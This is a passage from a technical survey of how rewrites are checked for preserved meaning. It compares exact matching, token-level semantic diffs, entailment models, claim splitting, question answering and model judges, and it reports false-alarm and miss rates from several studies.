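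Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites with their originals and noted recurring changes, without estimating how common they were. Some changes were harmless, such as "π → π*" spelled out as "pi to pi*". Others altered the content. One rewrite omitted the name of a laboratory method, another narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians", and a third dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. A check on numerals and capitalised terms can detect the loss of the method's name and of "Eurasians", but not the loss of "weakly" or a change from "may" to "will".

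The check also does not test what each number refers to. "Relapse fell from 40% to 25%" and "Relapse rose from 25% to 40%" contain the same two numerals, so the second would score 1 as a rewrite of the first. Because the program searches only for the source's items, a number the model invented would not lower the score.

Names cause similar trouble. Moskvina, Kotnis and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes a Good Paraphrase*, used software to recognise names, dates and numbers in pairs of German sentences and then compared them exactly. If one sentence has "John Doe" and the other has "Mr. Doe", the check treats the person as missing. That is a false alarm in most rewrites, since the reader still knows who it is. (Nakajima and Mizuno's program would compare the words separately, finding "Doe" but not "John".)

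The same check missed some obvious changes. It gave full marks to a pair of sentences in which a fire broke out on a Thursday evening in one and a Monday evening in the other. It also gave full marks to a pair in which damage of several hundred euros became a million euros, although the human reviewers rated that pair 0.10 out of 1 for overall quality. The software probably failed to recognise the words as dates or numbers, so it couldn't compare them. These sentences came from news articles and blogs, not from a model's rewrites, but every pair had passed a filter requiring an embedding similarity above 0.935. The check did flag a climate target whose deadline had moved from 2030 to 2020. The reviewers rated that pair's content similarity at 0.60, the same as for the fire pair.

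Exact matching works best when the client wants names and numbers copied verbatim, because changing a name to "Mr. Doe" then breaks that requirement and should be flagged. It also works well for direct quotations, where even a good paraphrase is wrong. Small differences in typography can still cause false alarms. Before comparing the texts, Nakajima and Mizuno converted curly quotation marks, long dashes, subscripts and similar characters to one plain style, which altered 46 percent of the rewrites. Without that step, a strict comparison could have treated "CO₂" and "CO(2)" as different terms.

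### Matching words by meaning

A diff can also compare what words mean in context. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, tested several ways of doing this. The most accurate, later called DiffAlign, computes a separate embedding for each token in its context, not one for the whole text. It then gives every token aᵢ in text A a difference score:

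diff(aᵢ) = 1 − max cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ)), with the maximum taken over all tokens bⱼ in text B

Here h(aᵢ) and h(bⱼ) are the embeddings and cos is their cosine similarity. The program searches all of text B for the token closest in meaning to aᵢ. The score is near 0 if there is a close match and higher if there isn't. Swapping the two texts gives scores for the tokens in B.

This removes two causes of false alarms. The method can still match words that have moved, and it can match "reduce" in the drug example with "rarer". But it doesn't check whether the matched words have the same role in both sentences. Every word in "Flights from New York to Florida" also appears in the reversed version. The embeddings reflect context, so the scores needn't be zero, but Vamvas and Sennrich say it is unclear which words a program should highlight in that pair. "May" and "will" could also get similar embeddings,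 since they fit the same place in the same sentence.

To test the method, Vamvas and Sennrich adapted a collection of headlines and image captions in which people had matched up phrases and rated their similarity. They called a phrase different if it had no close match in the other sentence, and they changed the labels for opposites such as "higher" and "lower", which the original collection treated as similar. The resulting test, iSTS-RSD, becomes harder in stages. The scores below are rank correlations with the human labels, multiplied by 100, for the best version of DiffAlign:

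| Stage (each adds to the one before) | Score |
|---|---|
| Single English sentences | 64.4 |
| With paraphrases making up half the pairs | 62.3 |
| Five sentences joined into a "document" | 57.9 |
| Sentences in a different order | 56.9 |
| One of the two texts in another language | 33.5 |

Reordering the sentences barely lowered the score, which is an advantage over an ordinary diff. Translation lowered it much more. However, the documents were artificial, made by joining unrelated sentences.

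### Results on real documents

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, tried the same task on real pages from Swiss government websites. They compared English pages with their German, French and Italian versions, with 224 documents per language pair. The versions differed because of translation errors or because someone had updated only one of them. One English page, for example, lacked a paragraph about locating emergency calls. Annotators marked the differing passages and rated each from 1 (a minor detail) to 5 (completely different). About 10 to 17 percent of the tokens differed, compared with 25 to 30 percent in iSTS-RSD.

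Every system did much worse on the real pages. These are some of the scores, on the same scale as before, with the range across the three language pairs:

| System | Artificial documents | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAlign, using the LaBSE model | 41 to 45 | 8 to 26 |
| DiffAlign, using Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 40 to 41 | 12 to 19 |
| GPT-4o, given instructions and three examples | 41 to 43 | 1 to 6 |
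| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the artificial documents | 78 to 82 | 1 to 5 |
| A second human annotator | not measured | 44 to 65 |

The score of the trained version of GPT-4o-mini fell from around 80 to almost nothing. It had probably learned patterns specific to the artificial documents, which were also shorter and contained more differences. A verifier's score on artificial tests may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on real documents.

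The human scores come from 25 documents per language pair that two annotators both marked, and they show only modest agreement. The annotators often chose different passages, and for German, one marked 348 and the other 139. When their passages overlapped by at least half, their ratings of how serious the differences were correlated at 76 to 90, so they disagreed more about where a difference began and ended than about its importance. Wastl and colleagues replaced one German annotator after an initial correlation of 9.4. Despite the modest agreement between annotators, the best system for each language pair scored less than half as high as the second annotator.

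The 2024 results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are a weak guide to what language models can do now, and no newer results on this test seem to have been published. The test also used an awkward format, in which the models had to give a separate number to every token in documents that averaged about 400 words. They sometimes returned the wrong number of labels, and Wastl and colleagues then cut or padded the list to fit. A current model that only had to list the changed claims might do far better. Comparing two languages is also harder than comparing an English source with an English rewrite, as the fall from 56.9 to 33.5 in the earlier test suggests. DiffAlign may therefore do better on ordinary rewording than it did on the Swiss pages.

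## Why do meaning checks reject faithful paraphrases?

Many checks that compare meaning still depend on shared words, even though they should ignore wording. They reject faithful claims more often when the claims reuse few of the source's words, and when a program has cut a long source into pieces. The evidence that they also reject harmless rewordings that use "not" is weaker than it looks, because many of the rewordings tested had probably changed the meaning. Recent model judges have done well on some tests, although at least one flagged overstatements that human readers didn't confirm.

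The pump manual can illustrate the four main kinds of check:

- Source: "The pump may overheat when the ambient temperature exceeds 95 °F. Operators often notice a burning smell first. The warranty does not cover heat damage."
- Rewrite: "The pump may get too hot in air above 95 °F. Heat damage falls outside the warranty. Repairs are expensive."

The rewrite keeps the claims about overheating and the warranty, leaves out the burning smell, and adds a claim about repairs. An ideal check would report only the omission and the addition.

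### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates how likely it is that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, or that it does neither ("neutral"). Developers train these models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. A verifier can use one in two steps:

1. It takes the source as the premise and each sentence of the rewrite as a hypothesis. The sentences about overheating and the warranty should score high for entailment. "Repairs are expensive" should come out neutral, which reveals the addition.
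2. It swaps the texts, so that the rewrite is the premise and each sentence of the source is a hypothesis. The sentence about the burning smell should come out neutral, which reveals the omission.

Many checks stop after step 1, so they test whether the source supports the rewrite but not whether the two are equivalent. They miss omissions, such as the deleted warranty sentence, and weakened claims. For example, "the pump will overheat" supports "the pump may overheat", and only step 2 can detect the lost certainty.

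Checking entailment in both directions gives the verifier two chances to reject a faithful paraphrase. If each direction accepts 90 percent of faithful paraphrases and the errors are independent, 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) will pass both. More will pass if the two directions tend to reject the same paraphrases. The entailment model rarely gives a faithful paraphrase a perfect score, so the verifier needs a cut-off. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which tests models on reworded questions, keeps a rewording only if its entailment score exceeds 0.75 in both directions and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini also judge it equivalent.

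*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule to mark answers, treating two as equivalent if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other, because an answer that leaves out minor details is often still correct. That makes sense for marking, but if the model hadn't added the sentence about repairs, the same rule would accept the pump rewrite even though it leaves out the burning smell.

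### Splitting into single claims

A sentence can contain several claims, only one of which is wrong. Some verifiers therefore have a model split the rewrite into single claims and check each one against the source. The pump rewrite yields three: the pump may get too hot in air above 95 °F, heat damage falls outside the warranty, and repairs are expensive. The score in *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of ways to detect unsupported content, is

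faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of claims in the rewrite

The pump rewrite scores 2/3. Omitting the burning smell doesn't lower the score, because the formula counts only claims that appear in the rewrite. To find omissions, the verifier would also have to split the source into claims and look for each one in the rewrite.

Splitting a rewrite into claims can cause false alarms if the model loses part of a claim. Suppose the source excludes only heat damage from the warranty, and the model extracts "Damage falls outside the warranty" from a faithful rewrite. A careful check will reject that claim. If the verifier rejects a text for a single failed claim, the risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of claims. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each claim, a faithful rewrite with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one, again assuming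 independent errors.

To prevent some of these alarms, the prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) instructs the judge to count paraphrases, reasonable summaries and reasonable inferences as supported. It also instructs the judge not to extract negative claims unless the reference text directly contradicts them. That probably avoids some disputes over things the text doesn't mention. But if a model added "The pump is not a fire hazard" to the manual, the claim could go unchecked.

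### Asking questions of both texts

A question-answering check works like this:

1. A model writes questions that the rewrite answers, such as "What falls outside the warranty?" and "How expensive are repairs?"
2. It answers each question from the rewrite and again from the source.
3. A program compares the answers. Both texts give "heat damage" for the first question, but the source has no answer to the second, which reveals the addition.

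Questions written from the source can reveal omissions. "What do operators often notice first?" has no answer in the rewrite.

The comparison in step 3 can have the same problems as a diff. Asked what happens to the pump above 95 °F, a model might answer "may overheat" from the source and "may get too hot" from the rewrite. A program that counts shared words would find only "may". Poor questions can also cause false flags. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) used this kind of check to see whether documents supported the premises in models' reasoning about scientific claims. The check wrongly flagged some premises because its questions were too generic or asked for a different level of detail than the document gave, so people had to re-check those premises.

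### Model judges

A model judge follows no fixed steps, so its verdict depends heavily on the question in its prompt. If the question is whether the source supports the pump rewrite, the judge should flag only the claim about repairs. The judges in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* must decide whether two wordings are interchangeable, and a judge using that standard should also flag the missing burning smell.

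A third option is to ask whether the rewrite would mislead a reader. In *FACTWASH* (2026), judges applied this test to notes a model had written from its sources. Almost all their flags on real notes were correct, but they missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human had flagged, often because the notes had kept the core fact. A low false alarm rate may therefore simply reflect a loose standard.

### How often do evaluators reject supported claims?

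Godbole and Jia tested five evaluators that check whether a document supports a claim, not whether the two mean the same thing. They used 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether the document fully supported the claim. Most of the claims were single sentences from model-written summaries and answers. Two of the evaluators were the January 2024 versions of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the other three were smaller models from the MiniCheck family, trained specifically to check support.

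These are Godbole and Jia's averages across datasets, counting unsupported claims that the evaluator accepted as missed changes:

| Evaluator | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.1% | 34.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 16.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.0% | 34.7% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 29.0% | 24.4% |

The rates also varied a lot between datasets. GPT-4-turbo rejected only 2.2 percent of the supported claims in one collection of news summaries, but it accepted 71.2 percent of the unsupported ones there. On answers to experts' questions, it rejected 31.5 percent of supported claims and accepted 46.9 percent of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the reverse on the same answers, at 46.8 and 33.2 percent. Averaging the two kinds of accuracy gives both evaluators about 60 percent, which hides the difference from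 anyone who cares more about one kind of error. (These figures use a fixed cut-off of 0.5, although Godbole and Jia also tried tuning it.)

Errors on single sentences added up across whole summaries. On one set of summaries, MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated the share of unsupported sentences by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. When one unsupported sentence was enough to fail a whole summary, it overestimated the share of failed summaries by 19 to 30 points.

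### Cutting the source into pieces

Some evaluators can't read a long document at once. A program cuts the document d into chunks d⁽¹⁾, …, d⁽ᴷ⁾, runs the evaluator A on each chunk with the claim c, and keeps the best result:

A(d, c) = max A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c), with the maximum taken over all K chunks

Checking a sentence against one chunk of the source at a time works if a single chunk contains all the evidence. Suppose a rewrite of the pump manual says, "Heat damage, which often begins with a burning smell, falls outside the warranty." If the manual's statements about the smell and the warranty are in different chunks, neither chunk supports the whole sentence. The evaluator then rejects the sentence even if it judges every chunk correctly.

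To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the same long documents, first whole and then in chunks of about 500 words. The effect was largest on WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, where chunking raised false alarms from 15.6 to 36.7 percent. Missed changes fell from 13.5 to 9.4 percent, because the model wrongly accepts fewer claims when support is harder to find.

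They also looked for claims whose evidence was probably spread across chunks, which they identified as claims with higher word overlap with the whole document than with any single chunk. In 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10 percent of these claims. The opposite change stayed below 5 percent. Chunking itself therefore seems to cause many of these alarms.

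Models that can read a whole document don't need it split into chunks, but a prompt can similarly limit them to one part of it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested prompts that made judge models base their verdict on the cited page of a legal case. The models caught more of the difficult bad citations, but their false positive rate, apparently the share of sound citations they flagged, rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. It rose least for Claude Opus 4.6 and most for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

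### Fewer shared words, more false alarms

Godbole and Jia measured word overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document. "Heat damage falls outside the warranty" has five such pairs, and the pump manual contains two of them ("heat damage" and "the warranty"), so the score is 0.4. "The warranty does cover heat damage" also has five pairs, and the manual contains four of them, so the score is 0.8 even though the sentence contradicts the manual.

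They divided the datasets into five groups by task and sorted the claims in each group into five bins by overlap. All the evaluators tended to reject supported claims more often when overlap was low and to accept unsupported claims when it was high. For summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. An evaluator with these tendencies might reject the faithful warranty sentence and accept the reversed one.

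This correlation doesn't prove that the wording caused the errors. A claim that shares few words with its source may also require more inference, which may be hard for evaluators however the claim is phrased. The human labels could be wrong too. Godbole and Jia assumed that they were accurate, but *Averaging Bias* (2026) questions whether the human labels in AggreFact, one of the collections they used, are accurate for individual sentences. A better test is to reword a text without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes.

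### Scores before and after rewording

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested automatic metrics on short summaries. They took summaries whose errors people had corrected with small edits, and had GPT-4 make other edits that should not have changed the facts, such as paraphrasing and simplifying. Some metrics' scores changed more after the harmless edits than after the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained evaluator, were especially sensitive to equivalent negations. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, gave the most stable scores.

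However, that judge sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary sources. It could therefore wrongly flag a faithful rewrite of fiction or of a document that contains mistakes. The problem may have eased since then. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), newer judges did not penalise sentences they believed to be counterfactual any more than human annotators did.

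*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) extended the test to summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, shortening it, introducing equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

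Mujahid and colleagues compared six metrics, which give scores instead of verdicts. Two versions of SummaC use entailment models, while AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are trained evaluators. BARTScore is based on how probable a language model finds the summary, given the source. These are the average scores for the legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated |
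|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores fell when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, but hardly changed when it paraphrased the stories and scientific summaries. BARTScore fell after nearly every legal rewrite. On the other two collections it averaged about 0.03 even for the originals, so it had little room to fall. MiniCheck and UniEval scores were steady until the rewrites introduced negations, which cut the scores by roughly 40 to 55 percent in all three domains.

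Simplifying the legal summaries raised most of the scores, while reducing their vocabulary had little effect on any score except BARTScore. Inserting a sentence from the source also raised most scores. This may be correct, because the source fully supports a copied sentence, which can raise the summary's average.

The average score can stay steady even when scores rise for some summaries and fall for others. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of the changes regardless of direction, they found that scores changed most for legal summaries and least for scientific ones. They suggest that scores for the scientific summaries were steadier because several papers often contained the same evidence.

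A lower score causes a false alarm only if it falls below the verifier's cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the drop in MiniCheck's legal average from 0.84 to 0.40 would probably mean many false alarms. But MiniCheck's average for the original scientific summaries was only 0.32, so the same cut-off would probably reject many of them even before rewording.

### Did the rewrites keep their meaning?

The test depends on GPT-4o having preserved the meaning, and nobody checked the full set of rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues instead used an entailment model, with the original summary as the premise and each rewritten sentence as a hypothesis. They counted only contradictions, so the check misses added claims that the original neither supports nor contradicts. It also misses omissions, because it runs in only one direction.

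The model labelled 54 to 68 percent of sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, compared with 0.1 to 5.2 percent for six other kinds of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because GPT-4o worked on whole summaries and may have spread a negation across several clauses. Checking one sentence at a time could then find a contradiction even though the whole summary still meant the same.

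The paper's own example makes that hard to accept. In the original summary, the choice of model for a physics simulation "primarily depends" on the nature of the problem, but in the negated version it "does not primarily depend" on it. The original also describes reliable performance in new conditions as an unsolved problem, while the negated version describes "ensuring unreliable performance" as a solved one. No other clause restores the original meaning.

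If many of the negated summaries contain reversals like these, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct. AlignScore may have missed the reversals, since its average rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on the negated story summaries. The study's most dramatic result is therefore poor evidence of false alarms, and it might even show that MiniCheck and UniEval, whose scores fell the most, detected the reversals better.

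The other rewrites also contain some real changes. One shortened story summary leaves out the two torches that light a prison and the contrast between the men working outside and the women locked up below. A support check should not lower its score for such cuts, because the remaining claims can still be supported, but an equivalence check should. In a simplified legal summary, "a draft ministerial decision following the Board's proposal" became "a draft from the Board", which changes whose draft it was. The entailment model found contradictions in only 0.2 percent of the simplified legal sentences, so it probably missed changes of this size.

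Kaliutau cites Mujahid and colleagues as evidence that harmless edits can change scores. Kaliutau also cites a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues, who found that loose checks on meaning had let altered texts count as valid paraphrases. The same problem probably affects the negated summaries.

The evidence from ordinary paraphrases is stronger. AlignScore's average fell from 0.52 to 0.38 when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, although the entailment model found contradictions in only 0.4 percent of the paraphrased sentences. GPT-4o could have added unsupported details that the entailment model missed, but it would have had to add many to explain the whole fall.

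Negation may still cause some genuine errors. In one of Ramprasad and Wallace's examples, a student who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day becomes one who did not realise that it wasn't, which is very nearly the same claim. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy changed greatly when the same negation appeared as a prefix instead of the word "not". Those models were solving logic problems, not comparing documents, but a judge that handles "unlikely" and "not likely" differently could easily misjudge a paraphrase.

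### Recent judges

Newer models have been more accurate on some tests. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York State Court of Appeals decisions and short claims about them, like the explanations lawyers put after a citation. The best model was 97 percent accurate. In Godbole and Jia's tests, GPT-4-turbo averaged 76.9 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

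The comparison makes the newer models look better than they are if the legal claims were easier. A model wrote the supported claims from the decisions, and other models may classify those correctly more often than a person's paraphrases. Accuracy also combines both kinds of error. Only a quarter of the legal claims were supported, so an overall error rate of 3 percent could include a false alarm rate of up to 12 percent, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's. Demir and Canbaz were more concerned that models still accepted some unsupported claims even when they had the full decision.

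In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges that could read the reference text flagged none of 300 correct claims, but it also accepted 42 of 300 altered ones. The panel was checking for consistency, and the alterations added material that the reference didn't mention. The lack of false alarms is also less impressive if the correct claims stay close to the reference's wording, since Godbole and Jia's evaluators did best on such claims.

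For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers. Eleven open-weight models then checked both versions against a table or figure, with each model judging each claim ten times. After grammar and fluency edits, the average share of runs in which a model accepted a supported claim changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The share of verdicts that flipped was mostly below 15 percent, and overall accuracy rarely changed significantly.

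Rewriting supported claims to impress reviewers lowered their acceptance by up to 6.5 points, while rewriting them in a more cautious tone raised it by 1.8 to 6.2 points. Both shifts may be partly correct, because a stronger claim needs stronger evidence. The cautious rewrites sometimes changed "30%" to "roughly 30%", even though the instructions were to preserve meaning.

Four researchers compared 282 rewrites with their originals. These included the persuasive and cautious rewrites and two sets in which the model had inserted a single word. The researchers judged 81.8 percent of all the rewrites consistent in meaning, but only 74.5 percent of the persuasive ones. They often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. The steady results for grammar and fluency are encouraging, but a table or figure shares few phrases with any wording of a claim, so Wu and colleagues' models had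 less opportunity to rely on word overlap than a verifier comparing two similar texts.

Judgements of how strongly a claim is worded seem less reliable. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared research papers' claims with their reported results and labelled some of the claims overstated. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims without seeing the model's answers. Both students agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. The sample was small, and the students agreed with each other on only 30 of the 40 claims, but the researchers still decided not to rely on the model's distinction between supported and overstated claims.

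*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found that two judges, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tended to agree on real errors in text that models had written from structured data, but raised different spurious flags.

Some apparent false alarms are correct, though. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce models to repeat particular false claims, and counted a judge's flag as an apparent false alarm if the answer avoided the planted claim. People then reviewed 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. The judge had found a different error in 22, two involved mistaken labels, and one was unclear. The original labels recorded only whether the answer contained the planted claim, while the judges were looking for any error. Godbole and Jia's rates are less open to this objection because their labels covered all the information in each claim.

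## What happens when the verifier does not know every permitted edit?

A verifier that understands both texts perfectly will still make mistakes if it doesn't know every content change the client permitted. If it flags every change its brief doesn't mention, it will flag some that were permitted, and if it accepts them all, it will miss unauthorised ones. Better reading reduces the false alarms caused by rewording, but it can't show the verifier which content changes the client permitted.

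### Two clients, one rewrite

A brief may state only some of the edits a client permits. Suppose two clients send in the pump manual with the same request, "Put this into simpler English", and both get back a version that defines ambient temperature. The first client is glad to have the definition. The second needs a regulator's approval for every added statement and wanted nothing new. The definition is a permitted edit for the first client but not for the second, even though both briefs state the same permitted edits.

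The verifier receives the source, the rewrite and K, which are identical in the two cases, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the verifier flags the definition with probability q, its chance of error is q for the first client and 1 − q for the second, and these always add up to 1. A human expert with the same three inputs could not do better.

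Knowing what clients usually want helps the verifier decide which edits to accept, but it can't learn this from the two texts alone. If nine in ten people who ask for simpler English would welcome an added definition, accepting one is right nine times in ten. Few of them would want "may" changed to "will".

### How much a gap in the brief can cost

Suppose a model makes 50 legitimate changes to a longer manual. Forty of them only reword the text, and the verifier wrongly flags two of those, or 5 percent. The other ten change the content with the client's permission, but the brief lists only four of them. If the verifier flags every content change that isn't on the list, it raises six more false alarms, for a total of eight.

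In general, the expected number of false alarms is

F = w × r + u × q

where w is the number of rewordings, r is the share of them that the verifier flags, u is the number of permitted content changes missing from the brief, and q is the share of those that it flags. Here F = 40 × 0.05 + 6 × 1 = 8.

| | From wording | From gaps in the brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 6 | 8 |
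| Reading error halved | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Perfect reading | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Complete brief | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Completing the brief removes six false alarms, while halving the reading error removes one. These figures assume that the verifier always recognises a listed change. If it flagged 5 percent of listed changes by mistake, a complete brief would leave an average of 2.5 false alarms instead of 2.

These proportions are invented, and others could reverse the result. In Godbole and Jia's tests, MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejected 29 percent of supported claims. At that rate, the 40 rewordings would produce about 12 false alarms, twice as many as the gaps in the brief, and a more accurate verifier would help more than a complete brief. If the client wanted only rewording, there would be no permitted content changes for the brief to omit. Incomplete briefs matter most when the verifier is already accurate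 and the job allows a fair number of content changes.

### Judges that know the requested style

Researchers who study style transfer routinely face this problem, because their systems are meant to change a sentence by making it, for example, more polite, formal, persuasive or positive. An evaluator then checks whether the rest of the content stayed the same. The usual evaluators compare the rewrite with the source by shared words or embeddings, so their scores tend to fall as the requested change gets larger. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) argue in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that such measures can't distinguish a change of style from an error in content.

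Similarity measures had nevertheless agreed fairly well with human ratings on existing collections of rewrites. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the successful rewrites in those collections simply happened to stay close to their sources. They therefore built a set of 500 rewrites in which closeness would mislead. Each source sentence had two rewrites:

- one with a large shift in style that kept the rest of the content
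- one with a small shift in style that stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail.

Of the 500 rewrites, 100 were written by hand and GPT-4o-mini produced the other 400. Three people who knew the requested style rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the content unrelated to that style. Their ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77.

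One source was the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", and the task was to make it more positive. In the rewrite meant to keep the content, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch". In the other, the Chinese president enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. The original headline supports neither the claim about stronger ties nor the one about the first lady, so a strict entailment check should flag both rewrites. The first is acceptable only because the task was to make the headline more positive.

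These are the correlations with the human ratings:

| Measure | Told the style? | Existing system outputs (average) | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | No | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | No | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (embeddings of single tokens) | No | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (trained similarity score) | No | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Pauli and colleagues' likelihood method, 8B model | Yes | 0.59 | 0.57 |
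| Llama 3 70B as a judge | Yes | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BLEU's negative score means that rewrites sharing more words with the source tended to get slightly lower human ratings. Pauli and colleagues designed the test to produce this result by putting the errors in the rewrites closer to the source. The test therefore shows that similarity measures can fail badly when permitted changes are large, but not that they fail this badly on ordinary rewrites.

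Pauli and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much the judge's 0.82 correlation depends on knowing the style, because they didn't try the same judge without that information. Their prompt always named the style, and the variants they tested only changed the phrasing or asked for an explanation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.83. A large language model also differs from BLEU or cosine similarity in many other ways, and it might have spotted the first lady without being told the style.

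### Scoring each word against the request

The likelihood method makes the role of permission easier to see. For a rewrite of n tokens, the content score is

C = (1/n) Σ log max(pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ, pᵢʳ)

A language model reads the source and the rewrite up to token i, then estimates the probability of that token under each of three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style (pᵢˢ), paraphrase it (pᵢᵖ), or repeat it (pᵢʳ). The formula takes the highest of the three probabilities for each token and averages the logarithms of these maximums over the whole rewrite. A token lowers the average a lot only if it is unlikely under all three instructions.

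Suppose the request was to convert the pump manual to metric units. To use invented numbers, the token "35" might have a probability of 0.6 under that instruction and at most 0.01 under the other two, so it contributes log 0.6, or about −0.5. The highest probability of the unrequested "will" under any instruction might be 0.05, so it contributes about −3.0 and looks more suspicious. Without the metric instruction, the highest probability for "35" is 0.01 and its contribution falls to about −4.6. The requested conversion now looks worse than the unauthorised change, even though the model processes both texts just as well as before.

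Pauli and colleagues don't report how the method performs without pᵢˢ, a comparison that would have shown how much the style instruction contributes. The method averages over tokens, so in a 30-token passage the penalty for "will" would lower the score by less than 0.1. It scores only tokens that appear in the rewrite, so it is poorly suited to detecting a deleted warranty sentence. On the sentiment task, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.09, compared with 0.80 for the Llama judge.

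### Changing only the criterion

Valjakka and colleagues did isolate the effect of what a judge is told, although they studied question answering and not rewriting. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a person labelled the resulting 900 answers as sound or faulty. Seven model judges then compared the answers with short reference answers, using prompts that set different criteria:

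- The strict prompt told the judge to flag an answer if the reference R failed to support any claim c in it (R ⊭ c).
- The factual prompt told the judge to flag an answer only if R contradicted a claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or a specific, checkable detail was false.

The strict and factual rules give different results when an answer adds something true. One model was asked which city the River Yarra flows through, and it answered Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The reference was only "Melbourne", so the addition breaks the strict rule but not the factual one. The human labels followed the factual rule.

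For the 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B, of which 166 were sound and 134 faulty, four of the judges made these errors:

| Judge | False alarms, strict | Faulty answers missed, strict | False alarms, factual | Faulty answers missed, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 1 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58 | 13 | 23 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

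With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 66 percent of the sound answers, compared with 12 percent with the factual prompt. On answers from another model, Mistral-7B, it flagged 144 of the 147 sound ones with the strict prompt. That prompt defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed these instructions, so it probably didn't misread the answers. Its flags count as errors only under a standard that allowed true additions, which the strict prompt didn't mention.

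Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less. It apparently let many harmless additions pass even when the prompt told it to flag them, and Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models interpreted the same words so differently. A judge that sensibly fills in missing permissions is convenient for most users, but less so for someone who meant the strict rule literally and can't tell that the judge has relaxed it.

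The factual prompt was also longer than the strict one and included a series of yes-or-no steps, which might have helped by themselves. Valjakka and colleagues checked this with GPT-5-mini by writing a short factual prompt and a long strict one. These are the false alarms among the 499 sound answers from all three models:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict criterion | 266 | 317 |
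| Factual criterion | 60 | 56 |

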